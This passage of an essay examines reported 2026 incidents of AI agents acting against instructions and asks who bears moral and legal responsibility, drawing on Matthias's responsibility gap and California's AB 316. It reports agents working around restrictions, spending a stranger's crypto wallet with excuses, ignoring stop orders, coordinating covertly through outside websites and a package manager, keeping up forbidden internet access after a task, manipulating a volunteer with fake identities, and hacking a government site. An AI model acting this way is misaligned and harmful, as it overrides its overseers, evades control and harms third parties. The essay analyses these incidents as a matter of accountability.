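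### Whether it happens elsewhere

If an agent has a goal that nobody specified, the goal should affect its behavior in unrelated tasks, so what happened in the other incidents of 2026 matters as well as how many there were. Several of them are not evidence of such a goal. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* separates OpenAI's agents, which worked around restrictions, from those of Anthropic, Google and Meta. These three companies traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. If an agent is told to attack practice machines and someone's mistake puts real ones within reach, that mistake explains much of what the agent does.

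Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had expected it to ask first, but then discovered that he had set its permission to "Always". The agent used a permission he had granted without thinking it through, and clearer wording on the screen would probably have prevented the problem.

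One of OpenAI's agents went further in June, when it found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, which the testers hadn't supplied, and used it to buy something its task required. According to Financiarul, the agent's reasoning considered whether it had permission, then argued that the wallet's details were public, that someone would probably steal the money anyway, and that the owner seemed to have abandoned it. Perhaps nobody had told the agent not to spend strangers' money. The case still favours the literal reading, since the purchase served the task, but the excuses suggest that the agent recognised the relevant rule and found reasons not to follow it.

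Other agents disregarded a refusal or an order. An internal OpenAI model tried to get data on hospital beds from a government website, which blocked its request. The model kept trying until it got 24 years of records, though it questioned the ethics of what it was doing at several points. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on ten outside websites, including a teacher's chemistry site, contrary to the instructions for their test. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, describes in Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* an agent that nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop.

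Yue's case is the clearest example of an agent disregarding an instruction, and also the hardest to interpret. She could not have distinguished an agent that had a goal of deleting email from one that had lost track of her instruction. In most of the other cases, the agent was stuck. In Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and its task impossible. The agents kept trying across these tasks, which could be because training rewards results and rarely rewards stopping.

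One case that doesn't fit is an OpenAI agent that found a way to reach outside services in June, though it knew it was forbidden to use the web. It then found another way to answer the question it had been set, but Financiarul reports that it kept developing its route to the internet even after the task was over, when the route could no longer help. Of everything disclosed in 2026, this comes closest to what pursuing a goal that nobody specified would look like. But it is a single episode, known mainly from a company's summary, and the agent may only have been carrying on with the last thing it was doing. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model unrelated tasks that don't need the web, under the same prohibition, and count how often it tried to get online.

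The public record mostly lacks the totals needed to work out how often incidents happen. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by October, and METR's database held as many as 44 by May, but both include only cases where something went wrong. Anthropic did give a total, reporting that it found its first three incidents in a scan of 141,000 transcripts. That figure is hard to use because it doesn't show how many of those agents had the opportunity to do the same, and because the scan, which Anthropic had left to an AI agent, missed a fourth incident.

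## Whether talk of an AI's own goals excuses the people who built it

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that ran the agents, and critics object to the companies' wording. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". In 53 cases the data included images that people had uploaded. Higgins complains that OpenAI's wording puts the responsibility on the agents. OpenAI could have stated the same facts by writing that it had run agents that sent people's images to outside services, and had failed to stop them.

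### The case against "rogue"

Higgins mainly objects to the word "rogue", which he takes to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited. He sees no sign of this in the incidents he discusses, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have forbidden its agents to hack into outside servers. It could have told them to find the information without entering private systems. Since it didn't, he suspects it wanted to see whether they would break in. He thinks journalists who call the agents rogue help OpenAI avoid responsibility for them.

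The columnist Anika Collier Navaroli makes a similar case in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Last summer, a young relative of hers connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a last name and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment", and Navaroli finds such language just as absurd for software. She recommends following the Associated Press, which warned journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and told them to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

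Navaroli's comparison partly helps the people she disagrees with. The child had, in her words, "a ton of motivation", and adults who know that a motivated child can work out passwords have more reason to lock things up. If an agent had aims of its own, OpenAI would likewise have a reason to take more care.

Naming the builder is good advice, but the ban on words like "want" is harder to follow. A reporter covering the Hugging Face attack should mention that most of the agents were after information about the grader, because preventing another attack requires knowing that. "Were after" means much the same as "wanted", and neither has to imply that the agents felt anything.

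Higgins's argument is weak for a different reason. It depends on what the instructions said. He may be right about the agents collecting data from websites. But the instructions for the Hugging Face agents did restrict them to the intended flaw, and The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* says that they evaded technical controls. If OpenAI's responsibility depended on its failure to prohibit what the agents did, the company would be less responsible for the worst incident than for the milder ones, and Higgins surely doesn't want that conclusion.

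People who want to hold companies liable also use the word "rogue." A panel in Washington in October 2026 was titled "AI Rogue Agents: Who's Liable When They Act on Their Own?" Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told it, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*. Forkast describes a proposed Stop Rogue AI Act that would make companies liable, including criminally, for loopholes they knew about and didn't fix. So calling an AI rogue doesn't have to excuse anybody, although a headline about a rogue agent can easily leave out the company's name.

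### The robot dog

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a more serious argument for excusing the builders, one that doesn't depend on what journalists write. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. This principle works well for ordinary products. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

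A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and while galloping around the flat it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the child's parents didn't ask it to. Matthias concludes that in more and more cases like this, nobody has enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He calls this the *responsibility gap*. He doesn't expect better engineering to close the gap, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

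Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving its battery and the ability to gallop, so they should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. This is a good answer to the example because, even if nobody could have foreseen the gallop, a toy that runs around people's homes will sooner or later run into a child. The designers could have planned for collisions without knowing how the dog would learn to run.

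### A harm nobody could have listed

The answer works less well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Keith also reports Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation as saying that the agents coordinated through a *package manager*, a program that fetches and installs other software. Leaving a note there harms nobody by itself. To prevent the coordination, someone at OpenAI would have had to realise that agents could exchange messages through a package manager, and then identify every other place where one agent could leave text for another.

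A general rule against communicating would cover all these places, just as "avoid obstacles" covers both sofas and children. But no sensor can detect every possible message the way one can detect almost any obstacle, so the rule would have to be an instruction in words, which works only if the agents follow it.

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue more broadly that releasing a machine able to harm people is "a human act", and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences. Matthias comes close to this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". The point seems more important than that, because a company can know that its agents are likely to do some harm without knowing what the harm will be.

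Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a volunteer into accepting its changes to a piece of software. Probably nobody had put that on a list. But if every run has the same independent chance of an unsanctioned action, the probability of at least one in the next 50 runs is

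$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{10}{122}\right)^{50} \approx 0.99$$

These were tests of hacking skill, and a mistake had made some of the tasks impossible, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. Matthias would object that statistics can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. He would be right, but someone about to launch 50 such runs can know that she should prepare for an error without being able to predict which one will occur.

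### Keeping a tiger

People who worry about losing control of AI can accept Matthias's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. They say a company that can't reliably steer what it builds takes on more responsibility by building it, as someone does by keeping a dangerous animal. The owner of a tiger didn't give it its goals and can't predict when it will attack, but she is still responsible for it, because those are the reasons it needs a strong cage.

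Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, apply similar reasoning to companies that use agents. They argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without human review. They want the legal question to be who delegated the authority, and they count a person as overseeing an agent only if she has the information, authority and time to stop it before it does harm.

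Matthias would reply that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. But he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the tiger example shows why it helps to separate them. If an earthquake breaks an excellent cage and the tiger bites someone, the owner may deserve no blame. There is still a case for making her pay, since she chose to take the risk and the victim did not.

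The comparison has limits. Keeping a tiger is a luxury, but one of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If its makers had to pay for every false alarm, patients there might get no diagnosis. This is a reason to spread the cost through insurance or taxes, as societies already do for accidents that are nobody's fault.

A tiger also usually has one owner, while an agent may have a developer, a vendor, a business that uses it and an employee who started it. The law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A company can avoid responsibility this way without claiming that the machine has a will.

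### One incident under two rules

Under *negligence*, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Under *strict liability*, they must pay for harm they cause however careful they were. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for Californian lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says strict liability has covered certain products, dangerous animals and other abnormally dangerous activities.

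The two rules can give different results for the same incident. On 18 June 2026, Live Science reports, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on healthcare met obstacles and broke into an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that the break-in cost the government $200,000. Suppose also that OpenAI could have confined the agent to approved websites, which would have cut the chance of a break-in from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. American judges sometimes treat leaving out a precaution as negligent if its cost, $B$, is less than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

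$$B < (0.30-0.05)\times \$200{,}000 = \$50{,}000$$

| Cost of confining the agent | Who bears the loss under negligence | Who bears it under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| $80,000 | The Australian government | OpenAI |

Having a goal of its own would not change any of these results for the agent. How well people could steer it matters under negligence, because that affects both percentages.

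Courts haven't settled which rule applies to agents. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a bill that would classify AI systems as products. Even that bill might not cover the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was apparently running for its own purposes and hadn't sold to anyone.

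### How the law treats "the AI did it"

At least one company, Air Canada, has argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after the trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt $812.02, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

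Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The same section defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so defendants can't use AI's autonomy as an excuse even though the law doesn't deny that machines can act autonomously, at least in the operational sense.

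TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would bar arguments about foreseeability and so risk imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the bill imposed strict liability, but also quoted another committee's view that it was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. California lawmakers clarified the bill in September 2025, and the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

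A company sued in California therefore can't argue that its agent did the damage by itself, but it can argue that the damage wasn't reasonably foreseeable. This brings back part of Matthias's gap. The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. It is fairly easy to foresee that an agent stuck on a research task might break into a website, but much harder to foresee that agents would plan an attack through a package manager.

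Employers can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted outside the scope of the job, and the Assembly committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would try the same argument. Dickinson Wright thinks it would fail. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a program is its user's instrument, not a legal agent. Insisting that AI is only a tool helps Higgins's cause here. But liability doesn't depend on AI being a tool, since a tiger isn't one and its owner is still liable for the harm it does. The excuse requires treating the machine as a legal person, as Air Canada tried to do, and having goals doesn't make something a legal person.

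The excuse is strongest under hacking laws, which generally require somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly. A company that didn't know what its agent was doing may not have had the required intent. LASST, a non-profit that campaigns for safe technology, has sued OpenAI under a Californian computer crime law, saying that the company can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". Even if AB 316 bars that defence, the plaintiff still has to prove every element of its case. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make those who build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. But speakers at the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because an agent did something unlawful.

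The Straits Times says that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Simon Chesterman, whom the Assembly committee quotes, wrote in 2020 that even a company's rights and duties trace back to human decisions, and that truly autonomous AI would challenge this view. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They would judge what a program did by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who designed or used it responsible. Courts would not need to find an intention in either the machine or the company, but they would still have to decide what care is reasonable when nobody knows how to make an agent fully reliable.

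### Blame and steering

People can largely decide who is to blame without settling whether machines have goals. Someone can still be to blame for an agent that is hard to steer, and making OpenAI pay Australia wouldn't by itself make the next agent easier to stop.

The two questions are still connected, because how well people can steer an agent affects which decision was careless. If a clear instruction would have kept the agent out of the Medicare site, OpenAI's mistake was not giving it one. If the agent would have ignored that instruction, the mistake was giving it internet access without a stronger safeguard.

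Liability also gives companies a reason to build agents that people can stop, but that incentive is limited by the most they could have to pay. The Washington panel discussed making AI companies carry insurance against catastrophes, modeled on an American law for nuclear accidents. Insurance would make more money available to victims, but it is a poor substitute for being able to stop the machine before it does irreversible harm.
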